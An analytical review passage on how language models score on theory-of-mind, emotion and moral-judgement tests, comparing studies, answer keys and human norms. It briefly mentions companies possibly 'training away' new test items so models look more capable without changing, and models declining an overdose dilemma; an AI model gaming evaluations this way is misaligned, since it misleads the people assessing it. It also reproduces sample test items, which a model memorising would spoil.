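This is good evidence against indecision, since GPT-4 never called the two possibilities equally likely. It is weaker evidence that the model had already made the inference when it answered the original question. The new wording offers both answers to choose between, which may prompt an inference that the old wording did not. The researchers also rescored the original replies, giving credit to any that mentioned the right answer as a possibility. Scores hardly rose, so most of the original errors contained no sign of the correct explanation.

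The explanations that the models added to their correct answers are not very reassuring either. The researchers sorted them into types, and the most common was circular. One example was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment "without realizing" that Jill had just bought them. Explanations based on what the speaker would have done had she known were rare. But no people took this version of the test, so we don't know how often they would give circular explanations.

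A second referee pointed out that a model too cautious to go beyond the text should also fail the hinting task, since a hint leaves the important part unsaid. The researchers answered that the hinting task invites speculation, while the faux pas question requires the test-taker to speculate and then commit to one conclusion. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have done so by asking a yes-or-no question about a hint, for instance.

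They also suggest that the caution came from OpenAI training its models to avoid false statements, which may have discouraged answers that lack full evidence. A third referee thought so too, and wanted the abstract to say that GPT-4 had reached human level. Testing the idea would require a version of GPT-4 without that training. Such training doesn't always seem to have this effect, since Meta also trained the chat version of Llama 2 for safety, and it answered "no" to the faux pas question almost every time.

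### One story, three remarks

The second referee had noticed a more basic problem. If the right answer is always the same, a model that tends to give that answer will pass. Without showing GPT-4 a story, the referee had asked it the first faux pas question, whether someone had said something they shouldn't have, 15 times. It nearly always answered yes.

This habit couldn't explain the published scores, which counted only the last question, where the right answer is no. But the researchers accepted the general point that a model that tended to say characters didn't know things would score perfectly on both wordings of the test. This looked like a real possibility with Llama 2, which they had added at another referee's request. It was the weakest of the three models on irony, hinting and strange stories, yet it got full marks on the faux pas test in all but one of its 15 runs.

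The control experiment used six new stories, each in three versions with different final remarks. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third version, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?", which implies she has recognised him. All three versions end by asking whether Amanda is more likely to have known or not to have known who Michael was.

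Each of the 900 people in this experiment answered a question about one version of one story. The models answered each of the 18 versions 15 times, in a new chat each time. The researchers used chi-square tests to compare answers to the neutral version with those to each of the others.

Compared with the neutral remark, people said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas (χ² = 56.2) and "knew" more often after the remark that implied knowledge (χ² = 143). GPT-4 (χ² = 109 and 18.1) and GPT-3.5 (χ² = 8.4 and 21.5) showed the same two differences. Llama 2 also said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas (χ² = 20.2), but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge (χ² = 1.8, p = 0.18).

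The table gives the percentage of replies to the first question stating that someone in the story had said something they should not have.

| Final remark | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral | 19 | 15 | 71 | 100 |
| Implies knowledge | 30 | 28 | 88 | 100 |

Llama 2 found something offensive in every story, even when a character only asked for directions to the bar. GPT-3.5 was not much better. On the ordinary faux pas test, where every story contains an offence, all three models would have looked equally good on this question and better than people.

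Strachan and colleagues therefore call Llama 2's superiority on the faux pas test illusory, and say it may reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance. The evidence supports this with two qualifications. First, the faux pas did affect Llama 2's answers, so they weren't entirely random or rote. Second, the statistical evidence that it treated the other two versions alike is weak, because the data are less than twice as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

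GPT-4 was also cautious here, despite the "more likely" wording. It declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers (47%) to the neutral versions, compared with 9% for people. Declining is arguably the best answer there, since asking for the bar reveals nothing about what Amanda remembers. But GPT-4 also declined in 17 of 90 answers where the remark implied knowledge, while none of the 298 people who read those versions did.

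A test in which the right answer is always the same can't separate skill from bias. A program that always prints "no" gets ten out of ten on the faux pas stories, beating the average person. If the tester adds ten stories in which the speaker did know, the program gets ten out of twenty, the average score for coin tosses. The two halves also need separate scores, because a total of ten could come from always saying "no", always saying "yes" or guessing.

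The false belief test in this battery has a similar weakness, even with its control stories. In the main stories, the character looks where she left the object because she doesn't know that it has moved. In the control stories, she looks there because it hasn't moved. A model that always names the first hiding place therefore gets full marks on both, as the researchers mention in their reply to the first referee. The control stories do catch a model that always names the last place mentioned. Of the five tests, only the irony test used the same question with two different right answers, depending on the story, and it was Llama 2's worst test.

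### Repeats of the faux pas test

Before Strachan and colleagues, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg tested language models on their own set of faux pas stories in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (2023). Across all four questions, GPT-3.5 got 73% right and GPT-4 got 74%. They judged that the models struggled, and that many replies seemed right only because readers interpreted them generously. This is known as the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot whose users saw understanding in its stock phrases. The circular explanations that Strachan and colleagues found could mislead a scorer in the same way.

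Holl-Etten and colleagues reported a much better result for GPT-4. They used the adult version of the test in English and German, with ten runs for each model in each language. One story produced missing answers, so the scores cover nine faux pas stories. GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages, compared with 95% for healthy adults and 89% for adults with mild autistic traits in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German. The paper dates from January 2026, but the researchers collected the data in November 2023, so the results don't cover newer models.

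In the earlier study GPT-4 had scored about 60%. The new prompt probably accounts for much of the difference. It told the models to decide on the single most likely answer, to be brief, and to put themselves in the characters' shoes. The first instruction has much the same purpose as the "more likely" question, so the result fits the idea that GPT-4 had been too cautious. The researchers added the instructions because the models had often offered several possible answers in pilot tests, but they don't report scores from those tests. They also used a different version of the stories and a later version of the model, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

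The scoring also differed, in that raters gave credit for a right answer even if it contained a word such as "maybe", and counted these words separately. Such words appeared in 36% of GPT-4's answers in English and 42% in German. Holl-Etten and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could help autistic people interpret social situations, and an answer full of qualifications is less useful for that purpose.

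Their version has six scored questions per story, and only one asks what the speaker knew or remembered. A model that got that question wrong in every story and everything else right would score 83%, about the same as GPT-3.5. A high total can therefore hide the error that Strachan and colleagues were studying. On two stories, "Apartment" and "Competition", GPT-4 got exactly 50 points out of 60 in both languages, as it would if it had missed the same question in all ten runs. "Apartment" is probably the adult version of the curtains story. "Competition" resembles a story whose last question, according to Strachan and colleagues' supplement, has two reasonable readings. The totals don't show which questions GPT-4 missed.

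The adult test includes ten control stories without a faux pas, which would help detect the kind of bias that Llama 2 showed, but the 92% score counts only stories with a faux pas. Holl-Etten and colleagues also gave the Social Stories Questionnaire, in which the test-taker reads 30 short passages and picks out any line that could upset someone. Ten passages contain an obvious example, ten a subtle one and ten none. This score also counts only the upsetting lines found, at one point each, with apparently no penalty for finding one where there is none. GPT-4 scored 63% in English and 67% in German, and GPT-3.5 scored 20% and 28%. In an earlier study, men averaged 60% and women 70%. Unlike the faux pas test, on which the average person scores close to the maximum, this test leaves room to score above the human average.

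### Newer models

The editors published the paper although the second referee never accepted it. In the final round of reports, the referee argued that passing a published test is the least to expect of a model that may have memorised it. If the training data contain 10,000 copies of "241 * 3728 = 898448", giving the right product doesn't show that a model can multiply. The researchers replied that they had included new stories, an irony test that wasn't publicly available and altered versions of the false belief stories.

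Memorisation is a serious concern for the high scores, especially on false belief, but less so for the faux pas analysis. A model that had memorised the answers to the published faux pas test would have answered "no", which GPT-4 failed to do. The stories with three different remarks were also all new.

Since then the published stories, the new ones and the explanation of GPT-4's errors have all been available online. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a related problem, "training away", in which companies may use new test items to update a model so that it looks more sophisticated but works the same way as before. If a 2026 model answered every faux pas question correctly, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it had become less cautious or had learned what testers want.

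Research on the models of 2025 and 2026 has used other tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models such as GPT-5, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The tests included false belief and strange stories but no faux pas stories. These models handled changes in wording and altered stories better than earlier models did. The researchers think that reasoning makes the models more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that it gives them a new way of thinking about minds.

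Another way to avoid a ceiling effect is to ask for probabilities. In an experiment from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. People's own knowledge of where the object is tends to bias such estimates. GPT-5 showed no such bias and was nearly perfect. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, assigned only 12% to 35% probability to the container where the character believed the object to be, and spread the rest over the other containers. It seemed to be estimating where the object could be instead of what the character believed.

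The referee had also cited FANToM, a stress test with several questions about the same belief. Under its strictest measure, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3%. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores above 60% for four models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5). People score 87.5% and do about equally well on every form of the question.

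## Testing emotion attribution: tests, answer keys and scores

In a false belief story, the plot determines the right answer. For example, if Nadia left her bicycle in the shed, she will look for it there. But stories rarely establish how a character feels, so two sensible readers can disagree. Two Italian teams gave ChatGPT the same 58 emotion stories and counted 54 and 31 right answers. The difference may be partly because they accepted different words. Some test designers take the right answers from a theory of emotion, others from experts or from the majority of a human sample. One well-known scale scores answers for complexity rather than correctness.

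Most of these tests come from research on emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand, use and manage emotions. The results below mostly concern models from 2023 to early 2025.

### Answers from a theory

The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) has 42 short items. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key is based on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, for example whether it helps their goals and who caused it. Relief goes with the end of something unwanted, so the correct answer is relief rather than joy. A few items describe only the general pattern, such as someone reaching a goal through their own actions, for which the correct answer is pride.

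Test-takers therefore get credit for using emotion words as the theory defines them, which is usually but not always how people use them. Alfonso, for example, might well feel joy. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated the plausibility of some of a model's STEU answers that had been scored as wrong, and some of those answers were reasonable.

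The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has 20 longer stories, each with clues to two emotions. In one, Rachel feels like singing and dancing before a concert. When the band plays her favourite song, her heart beats faster, and she closes her eyes and wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness". The answer key is based on theory and on research into which thoughts, urges and bodily changes go with which emotion word. To answer this item, a test-taker needs to distinguish finely between near-synonyms and know a little about concerts.

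A fixed key also lets researchers look for bias. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) used the STEU to check whether a stored user profile changes a model's answers. Alfonso's feelings don't depend on who is asking, so the right answers should stay the same for every profile.

### Answers from experts

The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) goes beyond emotion attribution because test-takers choose what a person should do about a feeling. In one item, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly. The test-taker picks the most effective action for him: have fun with friends outside work, concentrate on his job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. Experts decided which answers are correct, so a high score means agreeing with their advice.

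Two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) also deal with managing emotions, this time at work, but their keys come from research on coping and conflict. In the regulation part, the test-taker imagines a setback and picks two of four thoughts, two of which are helpful and two harmful. After a boss complains about neglected projects, for instance, one could recall a client's praise or conclude that the boss is always unfair. In the management part, someone else is upset, such as a colleague who has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. Each of the five options represents a different way of handling conflict, from giving in to competing.

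Each of the five is the right answer in four of the 20 management items, so a model that always picked the kindest option would presumably score around 20%. This balance protects the test against the kind of bias that produced Llama 2's high score on the faux pas stories.

### Six models on five tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave all five tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The human averages come from the tests' original validation studies, done mostly with students. The table shows scores as percentages, along with the average score expected from random guessing.

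| Test | Guessing | People | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-o1 | Copilot 365 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 20 | 60 | 72 | 85 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 81 | 78 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20 | 67 | 80 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| STEM | 25 | 52 | 75 | 83 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| GECo regulation | 50 | 56 | 87 | 89 | 92 | 89 | 78 | 82 | 86 |
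| GECo management | 20 | 45 | 82 | 74 | 75 | 68 | 67 | 85 | 75 |
| Average | 27 | 56 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 79 | 76 | 84 | 81 |

In Schlegel and colleagues' study, every model beat the human average on every test. For the significance tests, the researchers treated 60 model runs as if they were 60 people, so the plain averages are easier to interpret than the effect sizes. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o scored above the typical human level on the STEU.

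The headline comparison, 81% for the models against 56% for humans, combines two kinds of test. The models scored 18 points higher than humans on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, the only two tests that require naming an emotion, and 26 to 30 points higher on the three tests about managing emotions.

Some of that larger lead probably reflects the wording of the GECo questions, which ask people what they would think or do, not what would be best. Someone who admits that they would brood over the boss's unfairness loses points, even if they know that brooding doesn't help. People averaged 56% on the regulation part, hardly more than the 50% expected from guessing, and it is hard to believe that students and university staff know so little about coping. A model has no work habits to report, and Schlegel and colleagues say it was instructed to choose the correct option. The comparison may therefore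 be between what people say they would do and what a model can identify as good advice.

The human average also depends on the sample. In the second part of the study, 467 adults recruited online averaged 62% on the original tests, six points more than the validation samples. Most of the difference comes from the STEM, where they scored 69%. The comparison isn't exact, because they took shortened versions of the STEM and STEU.

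The six models got mostly the same items right and wrong. Their agreement across 105 items was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Companies train these models on overlapping text, and one of the products, Microsoft's Copilot, has used OpenAI's models, so six similar results are weaker evidence than six independent checks would be.

Items that were easy for people also tended to be easy for the models, with a correlation of 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the clues in the text in similar ways. That is possible, but this correlation means that human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' scores. A few items with debatable answers could also produce it, since people and models would both be marked wrong on them.

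### Items written by ChatGPT-4

Schlegel and colleagues wanted a harder test of ChatGPT-4's knowledge than multiple choice. They told it the answers to the items it had missed, then asked it to write new items of the same kind and decide which answers were right. To check whether it had merely reworded the originals, they had 434 people compare the old and new scenarios. The raters found no close match for 88% of the 105 new scenarios.

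Each of the 467 adults then took both the original and the new version of one test. They didn't know that a model had written any of the items. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| Test | Original items | ChatGPT-4's items |
|---|---|---|
| STEU (short version) | 63 | 62 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68 | 47 |
| STEM (short version) | 69 | 93 |
| GECo regulation | 54 | 65 |
| GECo management | 54 | 49 |
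| All | 62 | 63 |

The two sets were statistically equivalent in overall average difficulty, as Schlegel and colleagues concluded, but only because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The new STEM was so easy that it would hardly distinguish between adults, while the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original.

ChatGPT-4 wrote the answer key, so a score of 47% means that people agreed with it less than half the time. Either they missed something or the key was wrong, and we can't tell which from their scores alone, so "harder" may not be the right word. The researchers say that ChatGPT-4 can produce a first pool of items but can't replace pilot studies.

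People who did well on an original test tended to do well on its new version. The correlation averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for regulation. Most of the original tests were not very reliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a test's items rank people, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Only one original test reached that level, and the short STEU had 0.41. One person's score on such a test is therefore imprecise, although the average score of a hundred people can be precise.

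Participants who scored higher on a vocabulary test also did better on the original STEU and GECo management items, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.39. Language models have far larger vocabularies than most people, which may explain some of their lead.

### Answers from the majority

The Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) has four branches, which cover perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them and managing them. In one item from the Russian version, Maria is ashamed and begins to feel worthless, and the test-taker chooses whether she then felt oppressed, depressed, ashamed, shy or frustrated. Under consensus scoring, the answer key comes from the answers of a large sample of people. Most performance tests of emotional intelligence get their keys this way, according to *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (Vzorin,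 Bukinich and colleagues, 2024).

In the usual version of consensus scoring, an answer earns the proportion of the sample that chose it. Suppose 50% chose "depressed", 30% "oppressed", 10% "ashamed", 6% "frustrated" and 4% "shy". "Depressed" then earns 0.50 points and "shy" earns 0.04. The average member of the sample earns the sum of the squared proportions:

0.50² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.04² ≈ 0.36

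Someone who gives the most popular answer to every question gets the highest possible score, so a person who notices something that most people miss loses points.

This matters for language models because companies first train them to predict text people have written. A model might give the most common answer because it is common, without working out anything about Maria. If a model's probabilities for the five words exactly matched the proportions in the sample, it would average 0.36 at a temperature of 1, like an ordinary person. At a temperature of 0, it would always answer "depressed" and earn the maximum score, although its knowledge of emotions had not changed.

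A model's high score can show that it agrees with the majority more often than most people do, but not that it understands emotions better. Defenders of the comparison can reply that people are scored with the same key. A woman who scores 120 also got there by agreeing with the majority, and nobody asks her to prove that she didn't just guess what others would say. Researchers can check whether people who agree with the majority also handle emotions well in other situations, but a finding about people wouldn't necessarily apply to a model.

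GPT-4 did not simply reproduce majority opinion. Vzorin and colleagues gave it the Russian MSCEIT three times, with a new chat for every question. They left out the perception branch, which uses pictures. Human scores on the test average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Branch | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 124 | 128 | 117 |
| Managing emotions | 108 | 103 | 110 |
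| Using emotions to help thinking | 85 | 86 | 88 |

If the scores follow the normal curve, GPT-4's average of 123 for understanding is at about the 94th percentile, and its 86 for using emotions is at about the 18th. A model that always gave the most common answer would have scored high on all three.

The low result comes mainly from the section on what feelings would help with a particular activity, where GPT-4 scored between 73 and 81. It scored between 90 and 104 in the branch's other section, which involves matching feelings to physical sensations. Vzorin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks a deep analysis of emotional experience. That is a lot to infer from one section, especially as GPT-4 changed its answers to 40% of the questions in that section between runs.

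They also asked GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers on understanding emotions. Two psychologists judged nine of the explanations meaningless because they didn't make clear why GPT-4 had chosen the answer. Five of those nine accompanied correct answers, while two of the six wrong answers came with clear and logical explanations. A good explanation was therefore little help in telling whether the answer matched the key.

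The STEU and GEMOK-Blends results give another reason to doubt that consensus scoring fully explains the models' high scores, since the keys to these tests come from theory rather than a vote. But most people may still choose the theory's answer on most items, so a model could also score well by copying the majority. Items where most people disagree with the key would help show which a model is doing, because it should get them right if it applies the theory and wrong if it follows the majority. Schlegel and colleagues have published scores for each item, so this analysis would take little work.

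### Photographs of eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around people's eyes. For each one, the test-taker chooses one of four words, such as "concerned", "panicked", "friendly" and "serious". The photographs come from magazines, so nobody can check what the people in them were feeling. Simon Baron-Cohen's team chose a target word for each photograph and kept only the photographs for which enough people in pilot tests agreed with that word, so the answer key is partly based on consensus.

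A newer version, the Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, has 37 colour photographs of people of different races. The correct answer for each is the mental state the person was posing, which is a firmer basis than opinion.

Models improved quickly on the original test. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT-4 scored 26 and 27 out of 36 in two runs, against a human average of 26.2. Google's Bard scored 10 and 12, compared with 9 expected from guessing. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) reports that by February 2025, GPT-4o averaged 89% on the original test and 81% on the multiracial one, while people averaged 71% and 62%, in samples of 17,680 and 9,295. The paper's headline figures for GPT-4o are higher, at 90% and 83%, because they include runs in which the model first saw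 ten solved items from the same test.

GPT-4o's 89% is 1.3 standard deviations above the human average. Akben and colleagues compared GPT-4o's best runs with the best people and its worst runs with the worst, and concluded that it beat people at every level of skill. But at least one person got every item right, which no run did.

They also simulated votes on each photograph by groups of 5 to 90 people, pooling answers the people had given separately, and did the same with separate runs of GPT-4o. On a typical item of the original test, the human groups chose the right word an estimated 99.8% of the time and the GPT-4o groups 95.9%. On the multiracial test, the estimates were 96.0% for the human groups and 92.4% for the GPT-4o groups.

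These results bear on the objection to consensus keys. A model that always chose the most popular word would get nearly every item right on the original test, scoring far above the average person. This is partly because the test's developers removed photographs on which people disagreed too much. The multiracial result is less circular because that test's key records what the people photographed were posing, but the majority was almost always right there too. A model can therefore score above the average individual with only a good estimate of what most people would say.

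Voting helped GPT-4o little because its runs tended to make the same mistakes. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) also found this tendency in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*. They showed GPT-4o and people the photographs upright and upside down. GPT-4o did better than people on upright eyes and worse on inverted ones. On the original test, inverting the photographs lowered accuracy by about 15% for people and more than 50% for GPT-4o. On the multiracial test, GPT-4o's accuracy for inverted eyes fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

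GPT-4o's below-chance score on upside-down eyes means that its errors were systematic. It regularly mistook "threatening" for "scared", which people hardly ever did. Strachan and colleagues think it had probably seen far fewer inverted faces than upright ones in training. The result suggests that GPT-4o and people reach their similar answers for upright eyes in different ways.

GPT-4o was also more accurate for White faces than for others, while the people in this sample showed no such difference. The abstract of the journal version (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) no longer mentions this finding.

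Some studies have no answer key. In one described by Francisco de Vitoria University, 230 people and five models judged whether whole faces, including portraits by Velázquez, seemed distrustful, regretful or willing to forgive. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers resembled people's. Answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Grok were close to people's, Mistral's partly overlapped with them, and Claude's diverged. Without an answer key, the study can't show that Claude's answers were wrong.

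### Credit for complexity

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS) has 20 scenes with two characters each. In one, a boss tells an employee that their work is unacceptable, and the test-taker writes how each would feel. The scorer looks up the feeling words in a manual. A bodily sensation such as "tired" earns one point, a vague state such as "bad" two, a specific emotion such as "angry" three, and two or more distinct emotions four. If both characters get four points and their feelings differ, the scene earns five in total.

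ChatGPT-4 wrote that the employee might feel disappointed, embarrassed or anxious, and perhaps defensive or hurt. It also gave the boss several possible feelings, depending on the boss's motives. The scorer doesn't judge whether an employee would really feel that way. Listing several emotions is the way to get full marks on the LEAS, but it probably lowered ChatGPT's score in L'Aquila, because each Italian story has only one accepted word.

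Elyoseph and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4 and Bard both scored 97 out of 100. In a French sample of 750 people, men averaged 56.2 and women 58.9, so both models scored more than four standard deviations above the average. ChatGPT had also scored far above the norm a year earlier, and its score rose further within a month.

These scores probably don't show extraordinary emotional awareness. The original scale asks people how they themselves would feel, but the researchers replaced "you" with "a human" because a chatbot can't report feelings of its own. The instructions allow answers of any length, and chatbots by default write more than most people do. Both models also scored at the ceiling of the scale. Bard's 97 is particularly weak evidence of emotional awareness, since in the same study Bard did no better than chance at identifying mental states from photos of eyes.

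Testers could reduce the advantage of wordiness by limiting the model to the number of words people typically write. They could also ask it for the single most likely emotion and score that against a key, but then the test would no longer be the LEAS.

### Hidden emotions and newer models

Researchers still disagree about how well models recognise emotions in text. *Granularity paradox*, a 2026 paper on GPT-5, cites some studies in which GPT-4 came close to human annotators and others in which models lagged on complex or subtle emotions.

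Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that models were weakest on subtle emotions, in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. They had experts write 480 new items in Chinese and English, based on the same four branches as the MSCEIT, and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Some items are about emotions that a character shows openly, and others are about emotions that a character hides.

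| Model | Open, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Open, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 | 58 | 60 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 57 | 60 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 48 | 57 | 33 |

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions, and none got more than 38% of them right in English. These scores are much lower than those on the older tests, but they don't show that the models are worse than people, because there are no human scores on the same items.

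One of the hidden items also shows how much a model's score depends on the answer key. A senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The experts' answer is aversion or dissatisfaction. Most models chose "grievance", which Lv and colleagues interpret as mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt. A reader could defend either answer. "Grievance" is also an odd name for a feeling in English, and may be a translation of a Chinese word that fits better. If other answer options also lost some of their meaning in translation, this could explain part of GPT-5's drop from 58% to 32% between the two languages.

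## Testing moral judgement, where there is no agreed answer key

Most moral tests have no answer key, whereas emotion tests do, even if some of the keys are doubtful. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say that a nurse may hide from a dying man that his son is in prison. Agreeing with the majority doesn't make a model right, and disagreeing isn't a mistake like expecting Nadia to look for her bicycle in the garage.

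A moral norm describes what a sample of people judged. It can show that someone is unusual, and a clinician may have good reasons to treat this as a symptom, as J.S.'s examiners did. But the norm alone doesn't justify that conclusion, and a model's unusual answer could be better than the typical human one.

Researchers have mostly used three kinds of moral test. Stage tests score the reasons a test-taker finds important, and questionnaires produce a profile of values. Vignettes are short stories that people and models judge by answering the same question.

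### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s to measure moral development as Lawrence Kohlberg described it. Kohlberg's theory has six stages grouped into three levels. At the lowest level, people try to avoid punishment and serve their own interests. At the middle, "conventional" level, they seek approval and uphold the law. At the highest, "postconventional" level, they follow principles such as fairness and human rights, even when these conflict with the law.

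In the best-known dilemma, Heinz considers stealing a drug that his dying wife needs. The test-taker decides what Heinz should do, rates 12 statements by their importance to the decision, and ranks the top four. Most statements represent one of the stages, and a few are meaningless, to catch careless answers. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) gives examples from a newer dilemma, in which Timmy has to choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing an urgent software bug. One statement is about whether his company will fire him, and another is about whether he should follow his conscience and his loyalty to his friend.

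The P score measures how much weight the test-taker gives to postconventional statements:

P = 10 × (4a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₃ + a₄)

Here a₁ is 1 if the top-ranked statement is postconventional and 0 if it isn't, and the other three ranks are coded the same way. Someone for whom only the first and third choices are postconventional scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Their answer on whether Heinz should steal the drug doesn't affect the score. The test therefore has a kind of answer key, which comes from Kohlberg's theory and ranks reasons rather than decisions.

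Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, tested seven models on five of the six original dilemmas and four new ones. They left out the sixth, about a doctor who could give a suffering patient an overdose, because most models wouldn't answer it. For each dilemma they used 48 prompts, varying the order of the statements and possible decisions.

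GPT-4 averaged 55.7. In surveys of people, younger high-school students score around 20, older ones around 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. Tanmay and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 reasons at the level of a graduate student and that the other models, except GPT-3, are comparable to ordinary adults.

This ranking depends on the choice of dilemmas. All the models did poorly on the one about an escaped prisoner who has led an exemplary life, and Google's PaLM 2 didn't answer it. Without that dilemma, GPT-4's score rises to 58.8, and the December 2022 version of ChatGPT reaches 56.4, which is also in the graduate range. The human figures come from the original test, so they don't cover the four new dilemmas. GPT-4 did worse than most of the other models on one of these, about a teacher who can rent a home in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood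 if he keeps his meat-eating secret.

A low P score is hard to interpret too. Three or four of the 12 statements in each dilemma are postconventional, so a program that ranked them at random would average 30.6. GPT-3 scored 29.8, about the same as older high-school students, but it often just picked statements 1, 3, 5 and 7. Comparing its score with human norms would place it at a moral stage even though it had hardly responded to the content.

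*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports that postconventional scores fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. The review interprets this as a sign that models match the form of the statements rather than reason from principles. Such matching is possible because test-takers only have to recognise high-minded reasons in a list, not come up with them.

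### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, called foundations. The original questionnaire measures five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. For each of its 30 questions, people rate from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how far they agree with a moral statement. Their answers give one score for each foundation.

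American liberals tend to put care and fairness first, while conservatives weigh all five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) about equally. No one weighting is correct, so researchers can only ask which group's weighting a model's answers resemble.

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put this question to PaLM and four versions of GPT-3. They asked each question 50 times, starting afresh each time, and used the most common answer. Then they added up the differences between the model's five scores and a human group's average scores:

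D = |m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m₅ − h₅|

The human data came from 1,613 anonymous internet users and from 7,226 American and 478 South Korean college students. The table shows the distances for three of the five models. Smaller numbers mean closer profiles.

| Human group | GPT-3 DaVinci2 | GPT-3 DaVinci3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, liberal | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Internet users, moderate | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
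| Internet users, conservative | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| American students, liberal | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| American students, moderate | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| American students, conservative | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Korean students, liberal | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Korean students, moderate | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Korean students, conservative | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Four of the five models came closest to a conservative group, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may lean slightly conservative. But the conservative profile is nearly flat, so a model that gives much the same answer to every question will also look conservative, even if its answers don't favour conservative beliefs. This could explain why Babbage, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, was 2.6 from conservative American students and 7.4 from liberal ones. DaVinci2's profile was not completely flat, though, with fairness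 and harm ranked first and authority last.

Researchers can also prompt a model to take a political position. When Abdulhai and colleagues prompted DaVinci2 to be liberal, it reproduced the liberal emphasis on fairness and care. When they prompted it to be conservative, its answers were less like those of real conservatives than when it had no political prompt, because it gave too little weight to fairness. The researchers suspect that it had learned a caricature of conservatism.

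The questionnaire mostly covers principles, and a model may judge concrete cases differently. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues, who found such gaps and called them "moral hypocrisy". The term suits people better than models, because it implies knowingly betraying one's principles, and a model may just have learned to answer the two kinds of question from different kinds of text.

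### Stories that people and models both judge

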